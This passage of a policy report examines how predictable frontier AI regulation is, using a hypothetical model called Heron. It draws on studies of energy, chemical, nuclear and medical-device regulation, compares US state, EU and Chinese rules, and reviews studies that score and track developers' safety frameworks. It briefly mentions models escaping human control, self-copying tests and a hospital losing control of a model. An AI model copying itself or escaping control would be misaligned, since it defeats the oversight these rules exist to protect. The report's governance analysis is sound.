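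The requirement led companies to build more renewable capacity in states without such a history, but had no detectable effect in the others. Fabrizio had expected a smaller effect in those states, but told The Daily Free Press, Boston University's student newspaper, that the results were "even more stark". A clear rule with a set date can therefore be in force and still fail to increase investment because companies expect the legislature to undo it. American AI developers have similar reason to doubt that state laws will last while Congress considers overriding them.

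The comparison would mislead if states that repeal electricity laws also differ in other ways that put off investors, such as weaker public support for renewables or utilities that are harder to work with. Holburn (2012) has the same problem and compares only two places. Texas set a target in 1999 that rose to 5,880 megawatts of renewable capacity by 2015, and had far exceeded it by 2010. Ontario announced a target of 2,700 megawatts by 2010 and barely reached half of it. Holburn attributes part of the gap to greater regulatory risk in Ontario, but accepts that social, economic and environmental differences may have contributed.

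In Germany, a court ruling undermined the government's commitment to pay for the move to a greener economy. According to a talk at the Frankfurt School (2026), the green share of German companies' capital spending averaged 16% before the ruling and 10.4% after it. The companies could still borrow and raise money from shareholders, and their overall investment held up at moderate levels, so the speaker attributed the drop to lost confidence in the policy. But anything else that made green projects less attractive in the same period may also have contributed.

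Dolls, Link and colleagues (2026) studied companies' beliefs directly and found that companies that considered climate policy credible were far more willing to invest than those that did not. This difference was larger than the whole effect of the carbon price. The causation could run the other way, since a company that already plans to invest has reasons to believe in the policy, and it is easier for a company to say it is willing to invest than to do so.

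Another study from Germany reached a contrary result. *Regulatory Uncertainty* (Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht, 2009) examined power companies in the early years of the European emissions trading scheme, which makes them hold permits for the carbon dioxide they emit. Nobody knew how generous each later round of permits would be until the authorities settled the rules for that period. The study covered 80% of the German power generation industry and found that companies did not necessarily postpone their investments.

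They identified three motives for going ahead: to secure resources that competitors also wanted, to make better use of existing assets, and to relieve outside pressure. All three have plausible equivalents in AI. Heron's developer might hire scarce security specialists before a rival does, build a monitoring system on top of software it already runs, or tighten its safeguards because customers and politicians are asking questions. The simple model of waiting in the previous section includes these motives only as a benefit from building early.

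This case study had no comparison group of companies that faced settled rules, so it cannot show how much more, or how much sooner, the industry would have invested if the rules had been clear. It also examined whether companies invested rather than whether they cut emissions.

A survey by the Cologne Institute for Economic Research gives some support to both sides. Clean Energy Wire's *Energy policy uncertainty delays some companies' investments in Germany* (2017) reports that 9.1% of the companies surveyed said they had postponed investment because of energy policy, rising to 36.2% among those with more than €50 million in yearly turnover. These are the companies' own explanations, and a company that dislikes a policy has some incentive to blame it.

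*Greening the power generation sector*, a review of recent research on electricity, found the deterrent effect of uncertainty on investment "largely confirmed". The word "largely" seems right, because uncertainty usually delays investment that takes a long time to pay off, but some companies have reasons to go ahead anyway.

### Voluntary promises in the chemical industry

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In the years afterwards, the public came to distrust the whole chemical industry, including companies that had nothing to do with the accident. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989, its American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety codes that every member had to adopt.

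Like today's safety frameworks, the codes required companies to have procedures but let them set their own targets. One code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but did not specify an amount. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time of the study.

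*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members cleaned up faster than other companies. The study used the government's inventory of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies, and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was. It then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry.

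The companies that joined tended to be large and well known, and to pollute more than similar companies. After 1990, other things being equal, the yearly rate at which non-members reduced their pollution rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by less than 2. Members also improved slightly more slowly than non-members on a measure of performance relative to the rest of the industry, but that gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. They concluded with some confidence that the programme had not helped its members improve faster, and were more cautious about whether it had made them worse.

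Other explanations are possible. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. Responsible Care may also have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it. If those companies cleaned up as a result, comparing them with members would understate the programme's benefit. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, repeated the test with better data over a longer period, 1988 to 2001. They objected that the earlier study could not separate the effect of joining from existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. Its more careful version, which allowed for fixed differences between companies, depended on the few that had joined or left midway. The earlier study also relied on plants' unreliable reports of changes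 in output. A plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report the ratio of new output to old as 0.8, 8 or 80.

To get round the selection problem, the researchers used facts about a company's other plants. For example, if local regulators in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow, but the pressure doesn't directly affect Dow's plant in Louisiana. If membership works, the Louisiana plant should still get cleaner. The method fails if cleaner technology spreads between a company's plants, so the researchers ran statistical checks for that.

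The analysis found no reduction in pollution, relative to plant size, that could be credited to the programme. In some versions, members' toxic air pollution was 7–9% higher than that of equivalent plants outside the programme, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress. In the raw figures, however, members' air pollution fell by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000, while other companies' fell by 2.6%. A trade association could have published these figures, which were accurate, as proof of the programme's success.

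King and Lenox's explanation is that the programme protected the industry's reputation rather than the air and water around its plants. Overfishing a lake harms the fishermen themselves, but polluting a river harms a chemical company mainly if people find out and blame it, so the company can protect itself by improving appearances. Joining also helped poor performers hide, because the public could no longer easily tell them from other members. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treats this as one of three problems for any such programme: poor performers join to hide, members stop trying once they are in, and non-members benefit from the industry's better reputation.

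A nuclear power programme seems to have worked better. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American plant owners created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who considered it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its own critical assessment to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Few companies took part, regulation had reduced competition between them, and the regulator could punish a company that cheated. Because all three conditions were present, nobody can tell from this case which mattered most.

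In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. They examined which of those that committed to regulate themselves went on to improve their compliance with the law. Facilities were more likely to do so when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to do so.

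The result about threats is surprising. A possible explanation is that a company that makes a promise under threat may mainly want to end the threat, and is less likely to mean the promise than a company that makes it freely. That does not make penalties useless, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement. The study's main weakness is that facilities chose whether to commit, and those that did so without pressure may already have been better managed.

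The finding on surveillance is the most useful part for AI. Without an outside audit, California may not learn that Heron's developer has skipped a test. Illinois will require audits, which is closer to the conditions under which these facilities kept their promises.

Responsible Care eventually added outside certification. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, gives King's later account of what successful programmes have in common. They use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, often have third parties check compliance, and provide a forum for revising the rules. Both pollution studies cover the years before the certification, so they are evidence against unchecked promises but cannot show how well promises work when they are checked.

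### Shared rules across countries

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation gives device makers one set of rules for all member countries, which makes it a useful comparison for international AI rules. Approval is still slow under these shared rules. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (2026) reports survey figures of 19 to 22 months, on average, for a company to get its quality system and technical documents through assessment. It also notes that these figures are not fully consistent with the typical times for each stage of the technical assessment at large companies, which add up to about 24 months.

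Companies still have trouble working out what the regulation requires. *Exploring Impediments* found that lack of knowledge could keep makers of medical software out of the market, especially start-ups, and could expose them to legal risk. These findings describe companies under a shared rule and don't compare that with what they would have done under separate national rules. They do show that companies can be unsure how to comply even after governments agree on a text.

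In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town studied medical devices using a difference between European and American rules: the United States required more testing before a company could sell a device. Testing delays new products and adds to their cost, but doctors also learn from it which ones work. Using a model of supply, demand and testing, Grennan and Town estimated that the American requirements were about as good as possible for companies and patients combined, and that Europe would have gained from more testing.

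If the two had agreed on the European standard, companies would have had one predictable rule, but American patients would have been worse off. This estimate depends on the model and would change if delay were valued differently. Still, the case illustrates the earlier point that predictability is worth little if the shared standard is too low.

The argument for international AI rules depends on what happens when companies move from separate national rules to a common one. Neither the European reports nor Grennan and Town's study follows companies through that change, so these industries provide much weaker evidence about it than about the effects of guidance or of trust in a policy.

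### What carries over to frontier AI

The electricity and device studies mostly measure investments that companies hoped to profit from, such as wind farms and heart valves. Heron's pathogen filter brings in almost no money, so these studies are weak evidence that clearer rules would speed up work on it. Pollution control is a closer match, because the company pays for it and most of the benefit goes to other people. The evidence on pollution is also the least encouraging for voluntary frameworks.

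The small number of developers makes the effect of any AI rule hard to measure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries nearly every company tends to join a programme at about the same time, which leaves no non-members to compare the members with. Frontier AI has this problem, since sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments together. If their security improved over the next year, it could have been because of the commitments or because their models had become more valuable to thieves.

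Cooperation might be easier among a small number of companies, as it seems to have been in nuclear power. But frontier AI developers compete for one another's customers, which nuclear plant owners did not. A nuclear company therefore gave up very little by helping another run its reactor safely, while an AI developer that shares how it secures its weights, or holds back a model, may be helping a direct rival.

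The speed of change in AI weakens the comparison with medical devices in particular. FDA guidance helps because each new heart valve is much like the last. Each new frontier model may have abilities that no earlier model had, so its developer is more like a pioneer every time, and guidance about Heron might be out of date by the time its successor is ready. Guidance on securing weights should last longer because stealing them changes less from one model to the next. The findings about wind farms and policy reversals also apply better to long-lived security investments than to software filters that a developer can rewrite in weeks.

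Regulators in these other industries also had reliable measures, such as megawatts, pounds of arsenic and clinical trial results. Tests for whether Heron could guide a novice through making a pathogen are much less mature. A regulator that wrote today's tests into detailed guidance would make its expectations clear without knowing whether a model that passed was safe. The developer would also have less reason to look for dangers the tests missed. A requirement to keep improving the tests would be harder to plan for but probably safer.

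Finally, the studies concern harms limited enough for people to learn from them. *The Regulation of Medical AI* (Stern, 2022) examined the safety of approved AI products through adverse events and recalls. Rogers' finding that deregulation did not increase severe adverse events depends on such events happening often enough to count, and on companies paying when they are at fault. Grennan and Town suggest that monitoring products after sale could bring further benefits. An epidemic started with Heron's help could kill far more people than Heron's developer could compensate, and if the weights were already public, no recall would reach every copy. Monitoring after release would still be useful for smaller incidents that warn of a larger one, if the developer notices and reports them.

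## How far national and international rules agree

Governments largely agree on which documents a frontier developer should write, but much less on which models and dangers those documents must cover. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reached this conclusion by comparing nine texts. Its analysis runs to June 2026. Six of the texts are American state bills: California's SB 53 and its vetoed predecessor SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others are the safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic's proposal for a transparency law. CSIS chose Anthropic's proposal over other companies' frameworks because Anthropic wrote it for legislators and published it while the states were debating their bills.

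### What the nine texts share

All nine texts would have developers write a safety framework, publish it (with redactions if necessary), assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them. All except Anthropic's also include security measures, such as protecting a model's weights. Heron's developer could have started on most of this in 2025 without knowing which bills would pass.

The nine texts were not developed independently. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another working group and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. According to CSIS, largely the same companies commented on every text, and most of the state bills take their computing threshold from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. CSIS therefore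 attributes the similarities to parallel work by the same people rather than to Europe exporting its law.

This shared origin helps a developer predict the next American bill. It also makes the agreement among the nine texts weak evidence that the measures work, or that a government whose officials took no part would choose them.

The duties that all the texts share are also fairly mild. CSIS calls them the minimum everyone could accept. Legislators added an outside evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's legislators dropped a similar duty, but Illinois then passed an audit requirement. No later state bill in the comparison kept SB 1047's "kill switch", though Newsom's September 2026 order to state agencies could bring it back. Developers can predict much more confidently that they will have to publish a framework than who will check it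 or who could order them to stop.

CSIS found four differences in what the rules cover:

- **Who has duties.** SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers. Illinois also sets requirements for auditors, and SB 1047 would have covered companies that rent out computing power. The EU places light duties on companies that fine-tune someone else's model.
- **Which models.** The EU's lower computing threshold takes in many more models. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above the states' 10^26 operations and about fifteen between that and the EU's 10^25.
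- **Which risks.** All the state bills cover weapons of mass destruction, and serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits with little human control. Most add a model's escape from control. The EU Code goes on to societal risks such as large-scale manipulation.
- **How much harm.** The state laws concern disasters, while in the EU a single death can be a serious incident, as can a violation of fundamental rights or serious damage to the environment.

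Epoch's figures probably understate the reach of the state laws. The figures leave out models whose computing power outsiders cannot estimate, and the laws also count operations from later training.

Some of CSIS's details do not match the statutes. It gives Illinois's usual reporting deadline as 15 days instead of 72 hours, and says SB 53 will apply from January 2027, a year after its actual start date. It also says the states' definition of catastrophe requires both the casualties and the damage, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, like the California and New York laws, requires only one of them. An attack with Heron's help that killed 60 people and damaged no property would therefore count as a catastrophe.

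### Heron under four sets of rules

Suppose Heron's developer earned $800 million in 2027 and trained Heron with 3 × 10^26 operations. In March 2028 it releases the model to customers in the EU, California, New York and Illinois. It has signed the EU Code, and Congress has not overridden the state laws, so all four sets of rules apply.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
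|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^25 operations, or by designation | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Revenue that triggers the main duties | No minimum | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
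| Outside check | Independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions | None, but the developer discloses how far it used one | None, but the developer discloses how far it used one | Yearly audit of compliance |

The California entries come from the statute as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and the New York entries come from the amendment published by the New York State Senate. The Illinois entries come from the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, which predates the enacted version. *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), a summary of the signed law by Illinois Senate Republicans, gives the same deadlines and audit date. The EU Code's deadlines and its rule on evaluators come from CSIS's account of the Code.

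Suppose a hospital lets Heron adjust drug doses, then loses control of it, and a patient dies. The developer has 72 hours to report the incident to New York and Illinois, 10 days to report it under the EU Code, and 15 days to report it to California. If other patients are in imminent danger, it has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority in each state. These differences are inconvenient, but they create little uncertainty because all the deadlines are published. A developer that can report within a day will meet them all.

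If a thief copied Heron's weights and nobody had been hurt yet, the developer would not have to report the theft to any of the three states. All three define a critical safety incident in almost the same words, and a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under the EU Code, the theft would probably be a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer would have to report within five days.

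One framework could probably satisfy all three states, which require it to cover the same ten subjects. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

The outside checks differ more than they appear to in the table. An Illinois auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, sees unredacted documents, and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including with its own framework. If the developer had set a very high threshold for Heron's skill with pathogens and stuck to it, the auditor could find nothing wrong. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Evaluators under the EU Code test the model itself, but they aren't required if Heron is similar to a model already considered safe enough, or if the developer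 cannot find qualified experts. CSIS discusses the two checks under one heading, but paying for one would not meet the requirement for the other.

If Heron's developer had earned $400 million instead of $800 million, its EU duties would stay the same, but the three states would no longer require a framework or an audit. The developer would still have to publish a short report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. In all three state laws, the civil penalties for breaking those rules apply only to large developers, so it is unclear how the states would enforce the rules against a smaller one. If Heron had taken 5 × 10^25 operations to train, none of the three laws would cover it, whatever its developer earned.

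Lawyers disagree about how consistent the three state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an "emerging patchwork". Each description is partly right, because the laws are similar on frameworks but differ on deadlines, filings and audits. Nothing in the state texts appears to forbid what another requires, so a developer can comply everywhere by following the strictest rule on each point. This costs extra, but the developer knows what is required now. Its uncertainty is about whether the rules will still be the same in two years.

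### When one government accepts another's rules

A state can spare developers some duplication by accepting compliance with another authority's rule. SB 53 allows this for incident reports. Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents to a federal agency within 72 hours. California's Office of Emergency Services could designate that rule if it found it equivalent to or stricter than California's own. Once Heron's developer declared that it intended to comply by following the federal rule, a report to the federal agency would satisfy California's requirement. If the developer missed the federal deadline, it would also break California law. If Congress later weakened the rule so that it was no longer equivalent, the office would have to withdraw the designation.

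New York has nearly the same clause, except that the developer must send the state a copy of each report. The engrossed Illinois bill goes further, because following a designated federal rule can count as compliance with the whole Act, provided that the rule requires independent audits at least roughly equivalent to Illinois's own. Congress has passed no law that any of the three states could designate, although federal guidance could also qualify.

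These clauses cover only federal rules. A report under the EU Code does not count in California, and a report to California does not count in New York. Developers can still save some work informally, because California and New York accept a transparency report that is part of a larger document, such as the system card that developers often publish with a new model. But no state has agreed to treat a European standard as equivalent to its own. Such an agreement might do more for international predictability than another similar statute, because developers would know that one set of safeguards was enough.

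When California designates a federal rule, its own law, SB 53, stays in force, and its attorney general can punish a developer that breaks the federal rule. California would lose that power if Congress preempted SB 53, meaning that a federal law overrode it. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. An executive order generally cannot preempt state law without an act of Congress, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, which also covers American and European rules.

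If Congress preempted the state laws without replacing them, American law would be predictable but would require very little. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026, would have combined duties similar to those in the state laws with a three-year ban on state laws about AI development. A developer planning security for a data centre that will run for a decade would have had to guess what the states would do after the ban ended.

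The reported rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would override only weaker state laws, so someone would also have to decide which state laws are weaker. A federal law with a 24-hour reporting deadline and no audit requirement, for example, would be stricter than Illinois's law on reporting but weaker on audits. Unless Congress said whether to compare whole laws or single duties, developers might have to wait for a court to decide.

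### Covering companies instead of models

A developer also has to know whether a law covers it at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should apply to large AI developers and not to particular models. A company might come under the rules if, for example, its total yearly spending on AI research or computing power passed a set amount. (Ball joined the White House's science and technology office after co-writing the paper.)

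Ball and Ramakrishnan's main complaint about computing thresholds is that they go out of date. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed number of operations eventually covers models that are nowhere near the frontier. Legislators tried to prevent this in SB 1047 by also requiring that a model cost at least $100 million. Operations used in training are also an incomplete measure of danger, because a powerful system may combine several models with other software and use a lot of computing power when it runs. A regulator could keep updating the threshold, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt this would be easy.

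They also point to risks that have little to do with any one model's properties. Heron's developer has to protect its research secrets and watch for employees who might sabotage its safety systems, including between models. American law already regulates companies this way in insurance and financial services, where risky products change quickly. The proposal does not specify how strict the duties should be.

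Company-based coverage would make the law easier to plan for. Heron's developer sets its research budget before the year begins, but may not know how many operations training Heron will take until the training is over. A company that expects to stay covered can also hire permanent security and testing staff without wondering whether the law will apply to its next model. Company-based coverage would only help companies predict whether they are covered, not what the law requires.

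State laws already depend partly on the size of the company. California set a threshold of $500 million in revenue, and New York adopted it in place of a test based on computing, as Morrison Foerster explains. But the state laws apply only once a company has started training a model above 10^26 operations, and revenue is a poor guide to how advanced its research is. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing would have no revenue, though a spending test would cover it.

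A spending test could still miss a small company with a dangerous model. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model reportedly cost only $6 million, although CSIS notes that the total cost of the computing that led to it seems to have been much higher. Counting a company's spending over a whole year would include earlier experiments as well as the final training run, so it might catch a developer like DeepSeek, but it would not catch one whose total spending was low.

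The EU deals with this by letting regulators designate a model below the threshold. This makes the rules somewhat less predictable, because a small developer cannot be sure that its model won't be designated. Under an earlier version of SB 53, the attorney general would have had to report to the legislature if he found that smaller developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, and only a new law could have extended the duties to them. Those developers would have had plenty of warning, but the delay could be dangerous if one of them already had a model that could help make a pathogen.

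### How international the agreement is

Most of the agreement so far is among American states, and between them and the EU. The Seoul commitments reach further, and CSIS counts 20 signatories, up from the original 16. The signatories pledge to withhold models with unacceptable risks, and none of the three state laws contains a similar rule. SB 53 requires a developer to withhold Heron only if the developer's own framework does. But the Seoul pledge is voluntary and no authority can enforce it, so although Heron's developer knows what its rivals have promised, it can't tell from the pledge what they will have to do.

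Later summits put less emphasis on safety. Paris hosted the "AI Action Summit" in 2025, and India hosted the "AI Impact Summit" in 2026. CSIS describes a general shift towards investment, adoption and national sovereignty.

China regulates AI heavily, but mostly for risks other than catastrophic ones. Zhang and colleagues describe binding measures from 2023 that require companies to register generative models that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before releasing them. In this respect, the measures are stricter than the EU Code or the state laws, which do not make release depend on passing a government assessment. To pass, a company must show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and is adequately reliable. A more detailed national standard, recommended but not compulsory, covers 31 kinds of risk. Zhang and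 colleagues conclude that these rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and they urge regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks. Under the current rules, a Chinese version of Heron could face a demanding review without anyone having to test whether it could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

China's non-binding documents are closer to Western ones. The government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model framework with "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk. The red lines are essentially if-then commitments, because crossing one, for example by making harmful biological agents easier to acquire, can lead to limits on further development or release.

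Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before release and keep testing them afterwards. An updated version of the pledge in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed it. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but has not published the results.

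Zhang and colleagues see an emerging global convergence on safety frameworks. Their evidence supports this for what experts and voluntary documents recommend, but not yet for what Chinese law requires. The difference matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a developer holds back because it expects its rival to do the same and can see whether it does. Chinese law does not require DeepSeek to stop at a threshold, and an American developer cannot tell from unpublished tests whether DeepSeek has reached one. The dialogue on AI that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could eventually help with both problems. Developers have reason to follow the talks, but they cannot plan around them until they produce rules that companies in both countries must follow.

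International scientific work has gone further than international rule-making. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, found that most risk management was still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the panel that helped with the report, and the published list of those countries includes China but not the United States. The report makes no policy recommendations, and its panel endorses no approach to regulation. Governments that accept its evidence on biological weapons could still disagree about what Heron's developer should do.

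Technical standards might eventually supply the detail that the laws leave out, such as how to test Heron's skill with pathogens. California, New York and Illinois all require a developer's framework to describe how it incorporates national and international standards, but they name none. The EU AI Act lets developers rely on the Code only until European bodies publish a formal standard. China's AI safety standards committee released a draft plan in January 2025 that listed both existing standards and ones it had yet to write. In a foreword to Bengio and colleagues' report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw describes the world's frameworks for managing AI risk as "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks.

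A shared testing standard would probably make regulation more predictable than further agreement on general duties would, because developers already know they are supposed to test. For now, a developer that builds its tests early risks the standards bodies choosing a different method.

CSIS says that voices from the Global South were conspicuously absent from the process that produced the nine texts. The US federal government has no binding rule on catastrophic risk from frontier models. A developer that stays out of the EU and the three states does not have to write a framework unless the country where it operates requires one.

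## Studies that score developers' policies and conduct

American state laws and the EU Code mostly require a developer to write a safety framework and follow it. The protection this provides depends on what the developer promises, whether the promise remains in the next revision, and whether the developer keeps it. Researchers have scored all three, and a company can do well on one score and badly on another. Microsoft, for example, came fourth of sixteen companies in a study of conduct, but its published explanation of its framework revision left out a larger share of the changes than any other developer's.

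### What developers promise

*Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, is an early test of a single policy. It compares Anthropic's first RSP with the British government's guidance on scaling. IAPS recommended that Anthropic state how much risk it would accept, starting from what other industries tolerate. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 1,000 people, and the research IAPS surveyed put the highest tolerable rate of such events between one in 10,000 years and one in 10 billion years. IAPS thought Anthropic's thresholds probably allowed more risk than that. The range is too wide to give developers a single number, and IAPS wanted a government or industry body to standardise one.

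In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks that developers published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published a score for each developer on each criterion, 780 in all, along with the passages it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

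By this standard, Heron's developer would first state the risk it accepts, for example a one-in-a-million chance each year that Heron contributes to 1,000 deaths. It would then choose a measurable warning sign, such as a score on a test of laboratory skills, and a measurable standard for the safeguard, such as the share of dangerous requests a filter must block. It would use a model of how an attack might unfold to explain why a filter that meets the safeguard standard keeps the risk below the stated limit. If it could not meet the safeguard standard, it would pause. The framework would also name who makes each decision and who checks it.

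Scores ran from 34% for Anthropic down to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Most developers scored near zero on looking for unknown dangers, because they concentrated on known ones such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. None reached 25% on defining the risk it would accept, the gap that IAPS had pointed out in Anthropic's first policy. For loss of control over a model, developers typically described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would have ready.

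Independent oversight was also weak. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described such a position in detail.

Many of the promises left developers much freedom. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as important as whether to pause development. If Heron's developer promises only to consider a pause, a rival cannot base its plans on that promise. Several developers measured their risks relative to their competitors' models, which Stelling and colleagues warn could lower standards across the industry, one company at a time.

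The 18% average scores developers against a benchmark and does not measure how safe they are. The benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice, and three of the study's six authors had helped write it. Some of the missing items, such as proven protections against loss of control, may not exist yet, in which case no developer could promise them.

A second comparison in the study avoids most of that difficulty. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it matched the best developer on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, at 75% against a median of 20%. Appointing a risk officer or setting up an internal audit requires no scientific breakthrough, so a regulator could ask for these measures now, and developers could plan for them. The gap was narrowest, at 39% against 17%, for analysing and evaluating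 risk, where much of the necessary science is still missing.

The scores measure whether a framework contains a promise and how specific it is, not whether the promised measure would work or whether the company carries it out. Heron's developer could therefore raise its score just by writing that it will have an audit team. Since SB 53 took effect, though, California can penalise a large developer for breaking such a promise. Stelling and colleagues published their scores before the law took effect, and several developers, including Anthropic, have since replaced the frameworks scored in the study.

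### How the promises change

A regulator or rival can learn little from a framework's score on one date about how long its promises will last. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how the promises change and how much of the change a reader could learn from the developer's own account. Zhu collected the public versions of the twelve developers' frameworks and every changelog, marked-up copy and announcement that came with a revision. Seven developers had published at least two versions.

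Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and tracked 710 individual commitments, including weak ones. For each commitment in the older version, the coding records whether the newer version keeps it, strengthens it, weakens it, removes it or moves it to another document or a non-binding section. New commitments are a separate category. A change is material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly the developer is bound, what it will disclose, or what happens as a result. Rewording with the same force does not count.

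Suppose Heron's developer had promised that outside experts "will" test each model before release, and in the next version writes that they "may". That is a material weakening. Whether the change is silent depends on how the developer describes the revision:

- If it writes "we have loosened our commitments on outside testing", Zhu counts the change as announced.
- If it writes "we have updated our commitments on outside testing", the change is partially announced, because a reader knows where to look but not what happened.
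- If it writes only "we have refined our processes", the change is silent.

The strict rate counts partially announced changes as silent, and the lenient rate does not. Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account from the developer, and those eight contained 392 material changes: 140 announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. The strict rate is (118 + 134) / 392, or 64%, and the lenient rate is 118 / 392, or 30%. Someone who read only the developer's account would not learn what had happened to almost two thirds of the changed commitments, and would see no sign that three in ten had changed.

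Both rates depend on how finely one divides the text, because splitting a commitment into three can turn one silent change into three. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

The remaining four revisions were all xAI's. xAI published no account of them to compare with their 88 material changes, so the 64% excludes those changes. It also excludes five small revisions by Anthropic. Anthropic published a redline of each, a marked-up copy showing every edit, so Zhu set their silent rate at zero. Anthropic did not publish a redline of its largest revision, the third version of its RSP in February 2026. It explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments, but 67% of the material changes were silent on the strict reading. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of abilities that might require stronger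 safeguards.

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold for AI research partly by a doubling of the pace of progress from 2020–2024 rates. It replaced the number and dates with a comparison to "historical rates", and described the thresholds as "sharpened" in its announcement. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. Its next version kept only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not list the change among the twelve items in its changelog.

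The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision. With those included, slightly fewer than half of all material changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The figure also gives every change equal weight, so abandoning a promise to pause counts the same as dropping an item from a list. It is good evidence that developers tend to loosen existing promises, but a framework could lose several minor promises, gain one important one and be stronger overall.

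Loosened promises were also harder to spot. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings, removals and relocations went unmentioned, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and the gap was in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide them, since the employees who write a changelog may simply be proud of what they have added. Either way, a rival of Heron's that followed only the announcements would think its competitors were promising more than they were.

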